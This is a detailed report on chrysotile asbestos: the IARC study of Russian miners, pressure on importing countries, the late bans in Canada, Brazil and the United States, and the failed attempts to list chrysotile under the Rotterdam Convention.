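Asbest is a good place to test whether dust control works, because one enterprise ran the mine and the mills and kept records from the 1940s onward. IARC and the Izmerov institute in Moscow studied the enterprise's workers, and Joachim Schüz and colleagues published the main results in 2024.

The Russian government paid for the study and also defends the industry, so IARC set conditions. IARC's *Cancer mortality in chrysotile miners and millers, Russian Federation* (2024) explains that an outside advisory board met every year, that IARC coded all the causes of death itself, and that its staff linked the exposure records to the deaths only after both datasets were finished. This made it difficult for anyone to adjust one dataset to suit the other, but it could not rule out flaws in the original records, which came from the company and Russian institutions.

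The researchers included 30,445 people, about a third of them women, who had worked for Uralasbest for at least a year between 1975 and 2010, and followed them from 1976 to the end of 2015. They estimated how much dust each job involved in each year, then added up each worker's exposure. The estimates came from more than 90,000 dust measurements, which began in the factories in 1951 and in the mine in 1964 and ran to 2001. The researchers knew less about the fibres in the dust, because the company had counted these directly for only a few recent years. For the other years, they converted dust readings into fibre counts.

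Comparing workers with one another, Schüz and colleagues found that men with the most dust exposure were 1.40 times as likely to die of lung cancer as men with the least. The margin of error is wide, from 1.03 to 1.90, but excludes no effect. Olsson and colleagues then compared the men with the rest of the surrounding region:

| Cumulative dust (mg per cubic metre × years) | Lung cancer deaths | Ratio to the regional rate | 95% interval |
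|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 89 | 1.02 | 0.82–1.25 |
| 20 to 65 | 155 | 1.11 | 0.94–1.30 |
| 65 to 150 | 209 | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |
| Over 150 | 108 | 1.30 | 1.07–1.57 |

In the two dustiest categories, 317 men died of lung cancer, about 68 more than regional rates would predict.

Men in the study nonetheless had a 14 percent lower death rate overall than other men in the region. This does not show that chrysotile is harmless, because Uralasbest hired people who were fit for the work and examined them regularly, so they were healthier than average to begin with. The comparison between workers exposed to more and less dust largely avoids this problem.

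Smoking complicates the results. In a 2017 survey of current and former employees, 66 percent of the men smoked but only 9 percent of the women. The researchers had no smoking records for individual workers, but men in dusty and less dusty jobs smoked at about the same rate, so cigarettes are unlikely to explain the link between dust and lung cancer. That link was weaker among women, even though they had typically breathed more dust than men. Smoking and asbestos together may raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, as other research has found. If so, chrysotile is most dangerous for men on building sites in countries where most men smoke.

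Some evidence favours dust control. Men with the lowest exposure had almost exactly the regional rate of lung cancer. Among men who joined Uralasbest before 1975 and stayed for 5 to 14 years, factory workers had a 73 percent higher lung cancer death rate than miners, who worked in the open air. There was no clear difference among men who started later, and Olsson and colleagues think better dust control in the factories is the likely reason.

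The factory workers who started later had only 14 lung cancer deaths, too few to establish much. Many were still young for asbestos cancers when the study ended, and they were compared with miners who were also breathing chrysotile. Dust control probably saved lives at Asbest, but the study cannot show that it made the work safe.

Uralasbest also had advantages that few users of its product have. It measured its own dust, examined its workers and kept the same people for years. A small contractor renovating a building in Malaysia may do none of this. T. Jayabalan, a doctor who campaigns for a ban there, told CNA that contractors have foreign workers handle asbestos without proper training or equipment, and that a worker may fall ill only after returning home. Malaysian records would not include such a case.

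Controlled use protects people only if every crew that cuts, repairs or demolishes an asbestos-cement sheet follows the rules for as long as the building stands. Exporters can supply safety instructions, but they cannot enforce them on a building site in another country.

### Pressure on importing countries

Sri Lanka planned to restrict asbestos imports from January 2018 and end asbestos use by 2024. On 18 December 2017 Russia, one of the main buyers of Sri Lankan tea, stopped importing the tea. Russian officials said they had found a khapra beetle, a pest of stored grain, in a shipment. Within days Sri Lanka's government put off the asbestos restrictions and sought talks with Moscow, and Russia lifted its ban before the end of the month.

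The inference that Russia halted Sri Lankan tea imports to defend its asbestos mines is strong, though no public document proves it. Russia's official reason was a beetle, and countries do block shipments over pests. But the timing is on record, halting all Sri Lankan tea was a severe response to one find, and the Sri Lankan government acted as though asbestos was the real issue.

The threat worked because Sri Lanka earned far more from selling tea to Russia than it spent on chrysotile. At $500 a ton, even 50,000 tons of fibre would have cost only $25 million. In such a country, a health ministry that wants to ban chrysotile has to persuade colleagues responsible for an unrelated export industry.

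In Indonesia, campaigners' open conflict has been with local manufacturers. Consumer and labour campaigners wanted asbestos roofing to carry a warning label in Indonesian, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The manufacturers' association, FICMA, then sued campaigners who had brought the case. Foreign mining companies would lose sales if labels deterred buyers, but that motive is not evidence that they were behind the lawsuit. Indonesian factories that have invested in asbestos-cement production have their own reasons to fight.

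Opposing warning labels also weakens the argument for controlled use. A builder cannot handle a sheet safely without knowing what is in it, so a manufacturer who believes in controlled use ought to want the label.

Malaysia is a clearer case of lobbying, because a former minister has described it. The country already keeps chrysotile out of government buildings. In January 2025 Nik Nazmi Nik Ahmad, then environment minister, announced the government was considering a full ban, and a month later he told parliament it was considering a gradual one. He says industry pushed for a longer phase-down and officials chose a shorter one. He left the ministry later that year and believes a technical committee has since recommended a timeline.

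The Consumers' Association of Penang claims that the chrysotile industry derailed a proposed ban in Malaysia by playing down the danger. It also blames frequent changes of government, which could have stopped the proposal even without lobbying. The International Chrysotile Association declined to comment on what it called "unproven allegations". It argues that Malaysia already has a policy of controlled use and no demonstrated epidemic of asbestos disease.

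Malaysia recorded 27 cases of mesothelioma in 2022, and the Global Cancer Observatory projects 51 in 2045. Those are small numbers for a country of about 35 million people, but they leave out any migrant workers who fell ill after going home, as well as lung cancers caused by asbestos, which doctors cannot easily tell from those caused by smoking. The lack of an obvious epidemic is therefore weak evidence that the policy works.

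On 6 January 2026 the consumers' association and three other groups asked the new minister, Arthur Joseph Kurup, to complete a ban by 2027.

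## Canada, Brazil and the United States: late and partial chrysotile bans

Canada dominated the chrysotile trade before Russia and Kazakhstan did, and its officials spent decades promoting controlled use abroad. It stopped mining in 2011 and banned asbestos in 2018. Brazil's highest court outlawed chrysotile in 2017, but the country's only mine soon resumed exporting it. The United States banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989, lost the ban in court two years later, and did not replace it until 2024.

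### Canada: exporting what Canadians no longer bought

Prospectors found asbestos near Thetford, in south-eastern Quebec, in 1876, as McBride recounts in *From the Archives* (2026). A century later the province was producing well over a million tons a year, mostly around Thetford Mines and the nearby town of Asbestos. Canadian builders then stopped using the fibre, for much the same reasons as American builders. By the 2000s the mines were exporting over 90% of their output, largely to Asia.

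The federal and Quebec governments both backed the exports. In 1984 they and the mining companies set up the Asbestos Institute, later renamed the Chrysotile Institute, to promote controlled use. In 2002 Quebec's Parti Québécois government adopted a policy of using more chrysotile within the province, with little success. Meanwhile, contractors were removing asbestos from the Parliament buildings in Ottawa.

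The mines employed only a few hundred people by then, but they lived in a handful of constituencies, and federal politicians were probably wary of closing a Quebec industry. Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister, visited the town of Asbestos during the 2011 election campaign to promise the industry his support.

### The case against France

France banned asbestos from 1 January 1997. Canada worried that other countries would follow and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 1998.

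World trade rules forbid governments from treating imported products worse than "like" domestic ones. Canada argued that cement containing chrysotile was like the cement that French factories reinforced with cellulose, glass or polyvinyl alcohol, so France's ban discriminated against Canadian goods. The rules allow exceptions that are necessary to protect human life or health, but Canada argued that the ban was unnecessary because controlled use would protect people with less disruption to trade.

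In September 2000 a WTO panel agreed that the products were alike but let the ban stand on health grounds. Canada appealed and got a less favourable ruling. In March 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the panel should have considered the fibre's danger when comparing the products, because a fibre that causes cancer is physically different from one that doesn't, and buyers are likely to care about the difference.

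The Appellate Body also rejected the argument for controlled use. Every WTO member may choose its own level of health protection, and France had decided to stop the spread of asbestos disease. Controlled use would count as an alternative only if it achieved that goal. The panel had found that controlled use would leave a serious risk, especially for building workers and people renovating their own homes, who are hard to supervise.

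This was the first time that the WTO's appeal judges upheld a trade ban on health grounds. Other governments could now ban chrysotile with much less fear of losing a trade case. But Canada kept mining the fibre and selling it to countries that still allowed it, and Canadian governments supported the industry for another eleven years.

### Quebec's loan and its cancellation

The mines were failing commercially by then. The Jeffrey Mine, in the town of Asbestos, had been under bankruptcy protection since 2002, and its open pit was running out of ore. Mining at Thetford stopped in November 2011, which left Canada with no asbestos production for the first time in about 130 years.

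Investors led by Baljit Chadha, a Montreal businessman, wanted to build an underground mine at Jeffrey and sell the fibre to Asia for about another 20 years. On 29 June 2012 Jean Charest's Liberal government in Quebec agreed to lend the project C$58 million. The mine would have employed 400 to 500 people, so the province was risking more than C$100,000 per job. The Canadian Medical Association and the Canadian Cancer Society had long opposed the exports.

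In Quebec's election that summer, Pauline Marois, the leader of the Parti Québécois, promised to cancel the loan and spend the money on new industries for the region. She won a minority government on 4 September. Ten days later Christian Paradis, the federal industry minister, went to Thetford Mines, in his own constituency, and announced that Canada would stop opposing chrysotile's listing under the Rotterdam Convention. He said it would be illogical to keep opposing it when the only province that mined chrysotile was about to prohibit mining. He also offered up to C$50 million to help the local economy diversify.

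State support ended when it did because Charest lost the election. If he had won, the Jeffrey mine would have received its loan, and Ottawa would have had a mine to defend.

Commercial decline probably mattered more in the long run. Marois's own party had promoted chrysotile ten years earlier, when the evidence that it caused cancer was already strong. In 2012 no mine was operating and the mining districts elected Liberals, so she had little to lose by cancelling the loan. Doctors and campaigners had also made the exports an embarrassment in the rest of the country, but they had less effect while the mines still employed people.

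Canada's ban took another six years and came into force on 30 December 2018. It covers the import, sale and use of asbestos and of products that contain it. New export rules also stopped most foreign sales. Chlorine plants with asbestos diaphragms may keep using them until the end of 2029, and the government allowed shorter periods for servicing nuclear and military equipment. Asbestos already in buildings can stay there.

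The ban also exempts most uses of old mining waste, with no end date. Quebec has about 800 million tons of this waste, and officials and businesses around the former mines wanted to extract magnesium from it. In 2020 the people of Asbestos voted to rename their town Val-des-Sources.

### Brazil: a ban with an export exception

Brazil tried to ban asbestos while its mine was still operating. Sama, a subsidiary of the building-materials company Eternit, runs the mine at Minaçu, in northern Goiás state. A 1995 federal law let companies mine, process and sell chrysotile under restrictions. Several states banned asbestos anyway, and the resulting lawsuits reached the Supreme Federal Court.

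In August 2017 the court considered the 1995 law directly. Five of the nine justices who voted favored striking it down, one short of the six votes needed. Later in the same session, while deciding whether São Paulo could ban asbestos, the court held by eight votes to two that the federal law was unconstitutional. According to IHU (2017), a Brazilian university institute, this left asbestos legal in states without their own bans, including Goiás. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADI 3406 / RJ*, a case about Rio de Janeiro's ban, extended the finding to those states on 29 November by making it binding nationwide.

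Sama stopped mining in 2019. That July, Goiás passed a law allowing companies to mine and process chrysotile only for export, for as long as there was ore to mine. Governor Ronaldo Caiado signed it, and STG News, a small news outlet, names state deputy Rubens Marques as the law's author. Flanagan puts Brazil's reserves at 11 million tons, enough for about 66 years of exports at the 2024 rate.

Eternit first announced the "temporary" processing of ore it had already mined, enough for about 24,000 tons of fibre, and said it was not returning to mining, according to Crusoé's *Mesmo com proibição do STF, indústria anuncia exploração de amianto* ("Despite Supreme Court ban, industry announces asbestos production"). In November 2020 it announced that it would resume mining. Brasil de Fato reports that both the company and the state's lawyers justified the activity by saying that the product would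 be exported.

### Three and a half years for one decision

Brazil's association of labour prosecutors asked the Supreme Federal Court to strike down the Goiás law soon after it passed. Public prosecutors also sued Sama, and a federal judge ordered the mine to stop operating. On 23 January 2023 Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended that order until the Supreme Court could rule on the law. Sama was the only company using the law, so he reasoned that closing the mine would have the same effect as striking the law down, which only the Supreme Court could do.

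A month later the full court rejected an appeal that a national confederation of industrial workers had brought against its 2017 finding. Chrysotile mining was therefore unconstitutional throughout Brazil, but the country's only chrysotile mine was operating under an order from one of the court's justices.

The justices soon agreed that the export law was invalid but could not agree on when the mine should close. In his written vote, *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 6.200 Goiás*, Justice Nunes Marques (2025) rejected the export argument because the duty to protect people's health does not depend on their nationality or where they live. But he also quoted a study finding that Minaçu had never diversified its economy and that the mine was its main source of jobs and municipal revenue. The federal government's lawyers warned that sudden closure would put the town's survival at risk.

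In August 2024, while the case was still open, Goiás passed another law, which gives Sama five years to stop mining and processing. The five years begin only when the company and the state agree on a closure plan, which gives Sama a reason to negotiate slowly. Flanagan reports that they had no agreement by 30 September 2025. Nunes Marques considered five years reasonable but wanted to count them from the court's decision, which would have set a fixed end date.

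Individual justices interrupted the case five times by asking for more time to study it. Governor Daniel Vilela of Goiás met Justice Luiz Fux on 7 April 2026, three days before voting was due to resume. Vilela wanted Fux to request another pause and then add another vote for a five-year transition, according to *Daniel vai ao STF em tentativa de prorrogar extração do amianto* ("Daniel goes to the Supreme Court in an attempt to prolong asbestos mining"), a column in the Goiás newspaper O Popular. Fux eventually voted for the five-year transition. Officials and lawyers often meet Brazilian justices about pending cases, so his vote does not show that the meeting changed his mind.

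The court finished voting on 18 September 2026. O Popular's *STF decide por transição de cinco anos para o fim da exploração* ("Supreme Court decides on a five-year transition to end mining") gives the positions:

| When mining should end | Justices | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Weber (since retired), Fachin, Cármen Lúcia | 3 |
| After two years | Moraes, Zanin | 2 |
| After five years | Mendes, Mendonça, Nunes Marques, Fux | 4 |

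The newspaper's headline was wrong. The court needs eight votes to delay the effect of such a ruling, and only six justices wanted any delay. According to the court's own announcement, which Levi republished as *STF anula lei de Goiás que autorizava extração de amianto crisotila* (2026), the justices struck down the law unanimously and rejected the proposal to postpone the effects.

That appears to mean the law no longer protects the mine, but people in Goiás read it differently. O Popular's *Fim de operações em mina desafia gestão em Minaçu* ("End of mine operations challenges Minaçu's government") corrected the earlier report but described the closing date as undecided. Minaçu's mayor was planning for the mine to close in the next few years and asking the state and federal governments for help. O Popular's *O fim do amianto* ("The end of asbestos"), an editorial of 24 September, predicted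 that the court would choose between three and five years, although none of the justices in the earlier count had proposed three. In late September 2026, Brazil still had no settled closing date for the unconstitutional mine.

The justices first took up the validity of the export law in June 2023 and finished 39 months later. The delay greatly benefited Sama, which at its 2024 rate would have exported about 540,000 tons of chrysotile in that time.

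### The United States: the ban of 1989 and the court that overturned it

Brazil supplied all US imports of raw asbestos from 2021 to 2024, according to Flanagan. By then chlorine plants were the only users left, but the EPA had first tried to end nearly all uses in 1989.

In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule requiring companies to phase out most asbestos products over several years. It used the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. The agency expected the rule to prevent 148 to 202 deaths at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Asbestos companies sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the rule.

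The act then required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way to protect people adequately. The judges held that before imposing a ban, the agency had to consider milder options, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses, and show why each would fall short. They also objected to the cost of banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings, which would be $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years, or roughly $30 million to $40 million per life.

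Canada had asked the WTO much the same question, whether a measure milder than a ban would be enough. The WTO's judges let France decide how much protection it wanted and then asked whether controlled use would provide it. The American judges made the regulator prove that each milder measure was inadequate and that the extra protection justified its cost.

The EPA had an easier task with leaded gasoline, which came under a different law. Drivers also stood to save on maintenance if lead was removed. The asbestos rule offered consumers no comparable savings, and most of the deaths it would prevent were decades away.

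Parts of the 1989 rule survived, including a ban on new uses, but most existing uses stayed legal. According to National Law Review, the court's decision discouraged the EPA for decades from acting against chemicals already in use. American asbestos use kept falling, and by the time Congress changed the law, little industry remained that a ban could hurt.

### The rule of 2024

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. The EPA now has to decide first whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, without considering cost (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). It considers cost later, when it chooses restrictions. The EPA finished its evaluation of chrysotile in December 2020 and published the ban in March 2024.

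In 2022 the EPA proposed giving chlorine producers two years to replace their asbestos diaphragms, and the producers asked for more time. Scott Sutton, then chief executive of Olin, a large producer, wrote to the head of the EPA that a ban would make chlorine scarcer and the United States more dependent on imports. He said that Olin had already shut down 865,000 tons of yearly capacity that relied on asbestos diaphragms and had no acceptable replacement for them, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban*.

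Chlorine plants elsewhere have long used cells with a polymer membrane, so the technology existed. The difficulty was the cost and time of rebuilding a plant that has to keep supplying its customers, including makers of water-treatment chemicals. The final rule gave companies at least five years. A company converting three plants to membrane cells has until 2029 to finish the first, 2032 to finish the second and 2036 to finish the third.

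The exemption for imported gaskets runs a year longer. Most chemical plants had two years to stop using asbestos gaskets, but the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, may use them until the end of 2037. The Department of Energy, which owns the site, wanted time to finish disposing of nuclear material there.

### The Fifth Circuit dismisses the challenges

Olin and trade associations led by the American Chemistry Council sued because they thought the rule was too strict, as did a steelworkers' union and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, a campaign group, which thought it was too weak. The case went to the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the earlier ban in 1991.

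The new Trump administration hesitated over whether to defend the rule. In February 2025 the court paused the case for 120 days so that the EPA's new leaders could review it, as HarrisMartin's *5th Circuit Grants Motion to Hold in Abeyance Petition* reported. In June the agency asked for a longer pause and said it expected to spend about 30 months reconsidering whether permanent protection for workers could replace parts of the ban. The campaign group objected two days later.

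On 7 July the EPA withdrew the request and abandoned the rewrite. It told the court only that it had reconsidered and might issue guidance on protecting workers instead, according to Mondaq's *EPA Withdraws Motion To Hold Asbestos Case In Abeyance*.

Industry's opposition weakened too. Olin left the case on 6 May 2026, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Major Industry Petitioners Withdraw Key Scientific Challenge in Asbestos Litigation*. Two weeks later the trade associations dropped their challenge to the EPA's risk evaluation. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that they did so because the companies were already complying with a requirement, so winning would no longer have helped them.

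The judges heard the case on 1 June and asked all the challengers for evidence of standing, meaning that the rule had harmed them or soon would. Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026) reports that the government's lawyer defended the ban by asking what chemical the EPA could ever ban if it could not ban asbestos.

That question became more pressing on 15 September, when a different panel of the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent. The EPA had banned most uses of the solvent and tightly controlled the rest, much as it had done with chrysotile. According to National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*, the judges found that the agency had exceeded its powers and lacked enough evidence. The ruling was the first by a federal court to interpret the main provisions of the 2016 changes in detail.

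On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban for lack of standing, so the ban survived on procedural grounds. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reports that the trade associations had treated the harm to their members as obvious and offered evidence only after the hearing, and the judges refused to consider it. The union and health groups had described a general increase in exposure, which the judges considered too vague. The court declined to say how the methylene chloride decision would affect a rule like this one.

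If the trade associations had filed the right statements on time, the rule might well have had the same outcome as the methylene chloride rule. They may be unable to challenge it again, because the law allows only 60 days to challenge a new rule in this way, and that period ended in 2024. The EPA could still rewrite the ban.

### Who obtained the longest exemptions

Leaving aside asbestos already in buildings, these exemptions have lasted or will last longest:

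| Country | Exemption | Ends | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Old mining waste | No end date | Officials and businesses near the former mines |
| Canada | Diaphragms in chlorine plants | End of 2029 | Chlorine industry |
| Brazil | Mining for export | Unsettled in late September 2026 | Goiás state government and Eternit |
| United States | Diaphragms in chlorine plants | 2036 | Olin and other chlorine producers |
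| United States | Gaskets for nuclear disposal | End of 2037 | Department of Energy |

Canada and the United States banned chrysotile after their last mines had closed, so only a few industrial users were left to ask for more time. Brazil still had a mine, a town that depended on it, and a state government willing to contradict the country's highest court.

The American exemptions have the latest fixed dates but involve very little fibre. Flanagan estimates that chlorine plants used 50 tons in 2025. At that rate, they would use 550 tons from 2026 to the end of 2036, less than Sama exported in an average two days in 2024. American chlorine workers handle the fibre in a few plants that inspectors can visit, while most of Brazil's fibre ends up on building sites abroad.

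## The Rotterdam Convention: why chrysotile has not been listed

A company can often keep selling a chemical abroad after its own government has banned it, sometimes to countries whose officials know little about the danger. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty adopted in 1998 and in force since 2004, regulates this trade. Companies may export the chemicals on its main list, Annex III, only in line with the importing country's stated decision, a rule called prior informed consent. Chrysotile is still not on the list. The treaty's member states, known as parties, considered adding it at ten meetings in a row between 2006 and 2025, and each time a few of them blocked the listing.

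### From national bans to Annex III

The procedure starts when a government that has banned or severely restricted a chemical notifies the convention's secretariat, which UNEP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) run together. The convention divides the world into seven regions, and a chemical needs valid notifications from at least two of them. The Chemical Review Committee, a group of experts from member governments, then checks whether the notifications meet the treaty's criteria. For example, each ban has to rest on an evaluation of the risks, and proof of deliberate misuse is not enough.

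*Chrysotile asbestos*, a page by the Rotterdam Convention's secretariat, lists notifications from Australia, Chile, Latvia, Switzerland and the European Community. They cover three regions, more than the Convention requires. The committee recommended listing chrysotile in February 2005. A year later it approved a draft guidance document for officials in importing countries, covering the hazards and other countries' bans.

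The decision then passes to the Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of all member states. If the COP adds a chemical to Annex III, each party must state whether it will accept imports, refuse them, or accept them on conditions. Exporting governments must make sure that their companies respect these statements, called import responses. Exporters must also supply hazard labels and safety data sheets.

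Any party can block a listing, because the convention requires consensus for additions to Annex III. Governments had already failed to reach consensus on chrysotile before the treaty took effect, while they were using a voluntary version of the procedure. Experts recommended including five forms of asbestos in 2002, according to *Summary report, 9–13 October 2006* (2006) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. In November 2003 negotiators accepted four that had little commercial use left and postponed a decision on chrysotile. In September 2004 they accepted TEL, the gasoline additive, but again failed to agree on chrysotile.

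### What the parties agreed in 2006

Chrysotile first came before the COP in Geneva in October 2006. Before the parties argued about the listing itself, Yue Ruisheng of China, who chaired the meeting, asked them whether the legal and procedural requirements had been met. Most African countries, the European Union (EU), Australia, Chile and others said they had.

Canada replied that the COP was a body for policy decisions and opposed listing "at this time". On that view, meeting the criteria made chrysotile eligible but did not oblige anyone to list it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 October 2006* (2006) records that Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan, Iran, Peru, India and Russia backed Canada and asked for more solid scientific evidence. Ukraine and Iran also wanted more information on substitutes, which they said were more hazardous than chrysotile. New Zealand suggested listing chrysotile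 immediately but applying the rules only after the parties had dealt with these concerns. That proposal also failed.

By the end of the week, the parties had adopted a decision by consensus stating that chrysotile met the convention's requirements for listing but that they could not agree to list it. They put chrysotile on the agenda for the next meeting and encouraged governments to share information voluntarily in the meantime.

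Kyrgyzstan and Russia argued that the first part gave too much weight to the experts' recommendation and so reduced the COP's own power. In practice the COP kept all of that power, because the treaty sets criteria for listing a chemical but not for objecting to a listing. A party can accept that chrysotile meets the criteria and still refuse to list it, without having to justify its refusal.

Opponents of listing other chemicals have since been more careful. In 2025 Russia refused even to agree that three newer candidates, chlorpyrifos, mercury and methyl bromide, met the criteria for listing.

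### The changing group of opponents

The parties next discussed chrysotile in Rome in October 2008. Russia said that nobody had proved it caused cancer and that 60,000 jobs depended on it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 28 October 2008*. Russia had not yet joined the treaty, as *India isolated in Rome for playing into industry hands* points out, so it could argue against the listing but not block it. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *International Toxics Convention Wrecked* counts eight countries that objected and says that Canada declined to state its position. *Canada Again Serves as Roadblock at Rotterdam Convention on Asbestos*, by the international union federation IndustriALL, accuses Canadian delegates of organising the objecting countries behind the scenes. Both groups were campaigning for the listing, and neither account proves what Canada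 did in private, but Canada's public position three years later is consistent with the accusation.

At that 2011 meeting, India reversed its position and supported listing. It also agreed to chair a small group to discuss the remaining objections, according to the Indian newspaper The Hindu. Canada said it would not join a consensus. Delegates who wanted the listing signed a *Declaration on Chrysotile Asbestos* (2011), complaining that the opponents' reasons had nothing to do with the convention's criteria.

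Canada dropped its opposition to listing chrysotile in 2012, after Quebec's government changed. Russia had joined the convention by the next conference of the parties, in 2013. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention 2013* (2013) describes a French victims' leader denouncing a "Russian-led veto" at a demonstration during the meeting.

Six parties objected to listing chrysotile in 2023, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023), and six did so again on 7 May 2025. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025), a daily report from the 2025 meeting, summarises their arguments. Russia and Kyrgyzstan claimed there was no evidence of harm from chrysotile, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Belarus, India, Laos and Kyrgyzstan said chrysotile was important to their economies. Zimbabwe asked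 the parties to wait for new evidence.

Zimbabwe had taken the opponents' side as an observer in 2006, when Indonesia also backed Canada, according to a speaker-by-speaker account by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (2006). These are the known opponents at each meeting, including some countries that were not yet parties:

| COP | Opponents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine, Zimbabwe | Earth Negotiations Bulletin; International Ban Asbestos Secretariat |
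| 2008 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Mexico, Pakistan, Philippines, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam | Earth Negotiations Bulletin; International Ban Asbestos Secretariat |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam | The Hindu, for Canada |
| 2013 | Russia and others | International Ban Asbestos Secretariat |
| 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022 | No consensus | Rotterdam Convention |
| 2023 | Six parties, unnamed | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |
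| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia; Zimbabwe asked for a delay | Allan and colleagues |

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are on all four of the fuller lists, while most of the other countries are on only some of them. Iran and Mexico, former opponents, spoke in favour of listing in 2025, along with about 30 other countries and the EU. Malaysia supported it too, although private builders there may still import chrysotile.

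So did Brazil, whose mine was still exporting chrysotile. Its government risked little by doing so, because exporters can still legally sell a listed chemical to any country that accepts it. Kazakhstan and Russia could have taken the same position if they believed that listing would have no effect beyond what the treaty requires.

The opposition has also gained members. Belarus objected to listing chrysotile in 2025, at the same meeting that welcomed it as a new party to the convention.

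Under a consensus rule, even one remaining objection blocks the listing. Suppose each of the six opponents from 2025 independently has an even chance of dropping its objection by the next meeting. The chance that all six do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Even if each had an 80 percent chance, the chance of consensus would be only about 26 percent (0.8⁶).

Governments don't really decide independently. Laos or Kyrgyzstan might well follow if Russia and Kazakhstan changed their minds, which would make the odds better than this. But the two large exporters have the most to lose, and nothing in their statements suggests that they are close to agreeing to list chrysotile.

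### The 2023 proposal for a new annex

Opponents can veto a listing but not an amendment to the convention itself, which the parties may adopt as a last resort by a three-quarters vote of those present and voting. Supporters of listing have tried to use this rule to get around the veto.

In October 2016, twelve African countries made an early proposal to amend Article 22, which contains the consensus requirement. The parties discussed it in 2017 but did not finish, and the sponsors withdrew it in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*.

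In October 2022, Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed leaving Annex III unchanged and adding a second list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the expert committee had recommended listing but the COP had failed to list. Mali later withdrew, but 12 more countries joined, including Colombia, Ghana, Nigeria, Norway and the United Kingdom.

Annex VIII would have applied only to states that ratified it. Those states would first try to add a chemical by consensus, and if that failed, three-quarters of them could vote to add it. Prior informed consent would then apply to trade in that chemical among them. Countries that did not ratify would have no new duties. If the COP later added the same chemical to Annex III, that listing would replace the one in Annex VIII.

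The parties met in Geneva in May 2023 and spent two days arguing over who should chair the talks on the proposal. Some objected that both suggested chairs came from countries that supported the proposal. The talks made no progress, and on 12 May, the last day, the COP's president, Ana Berejiani, suggested postponing the matter until 2025, but Nigeria asked for a vote instead.

Opponents replied with procedural objections. Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had changed the text so much that it counted as a new proposal, which parties were entitled to see six months in advance. China argued that the new annex would in effect amend Annex III, so Article 22 applied and the parties needed consensus. Thirty countries, including Japan, Kenya and Malaysia, spoke in favour of waiting. Many said the parties could hardly have exhausted every effort at consensus on a proposal that had come to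 only one meeting.

Berejiani ruled that the vote could go ahead, and Russia appealed. In a secret ballot, 90 of 141 parties upheld her ruling. Russia appealed again because the revised text was not available in all six UN languages, and lost, with 95 of 141 parties supporting Berejiani. The voting took about six hours.

In the final secret ballot, 92 of the 132 parties voting (69.7 percent) supported the amendment. It needed 99 votes to reach 75 percent.

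The sponsors lost by seven votes, but that makes the result sound closer than it was. Seven more would have been enough only if they came from parties that had voted against. A new supporter who had not voted before would also raise the total, and with it the number of votes required. If *x* extra parties had all voted yes, the sponsors would have needed

(92 + *x*) / (132 + *x*) ≥ 0.75

which gives *x* ≥ 28. The convention had 165 parties at the time, so 33 cast no vote that counted, and the sponsors would have needed nearly all of them.

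Adopting the amendment would not have brought chrysotile under control quickly. States would have had to ratify it before it bound them, and ratification can be very slow. Parties to the Basel Convention, a related treaty on hazardous waste, adopted a ban on certain waste exports in 1995, but it took effect only in December 2019.

The main producers could also have stayed out of Annex VIII. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil spoke against holding the vote. The annex could have created obligations between Australia and Ghana, but neither sells chrysotile. It would have had more effect on pesticides made in countries willing to ratify it.

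### The argument for consensus

China told the meeting that voting on matters of substance subjects the minority to the majority and harms all the parties. This argument has some force for a trade treaty. Prior informed consent depends on exporting governments to stop shipments that an importer has refused, because the convention cannot stop them itself. An outvoted exporter has less reason to enforce the rule than one that agreed to it.

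India objected to the voting system on other grounds. Each country has one vote regardless of its population, and India said the 40 countries that voted against the amendment had more than half of the world's people. The ballot was secret, so nobody can check this exactly, but it is plausible. India and China alone have over a third of the world's population, and Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia had also argued against a vote.

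Population is a weaker argument for the veto over chrysotile, though. If it matters that 40 large countries voted no, it should also matter that most countries want the listing, and a rule that lets Kyrgyzstan stop everyone else is even less democratic than a three-quarters vote. India's point better supports weighting votes by population than requiring consensus.

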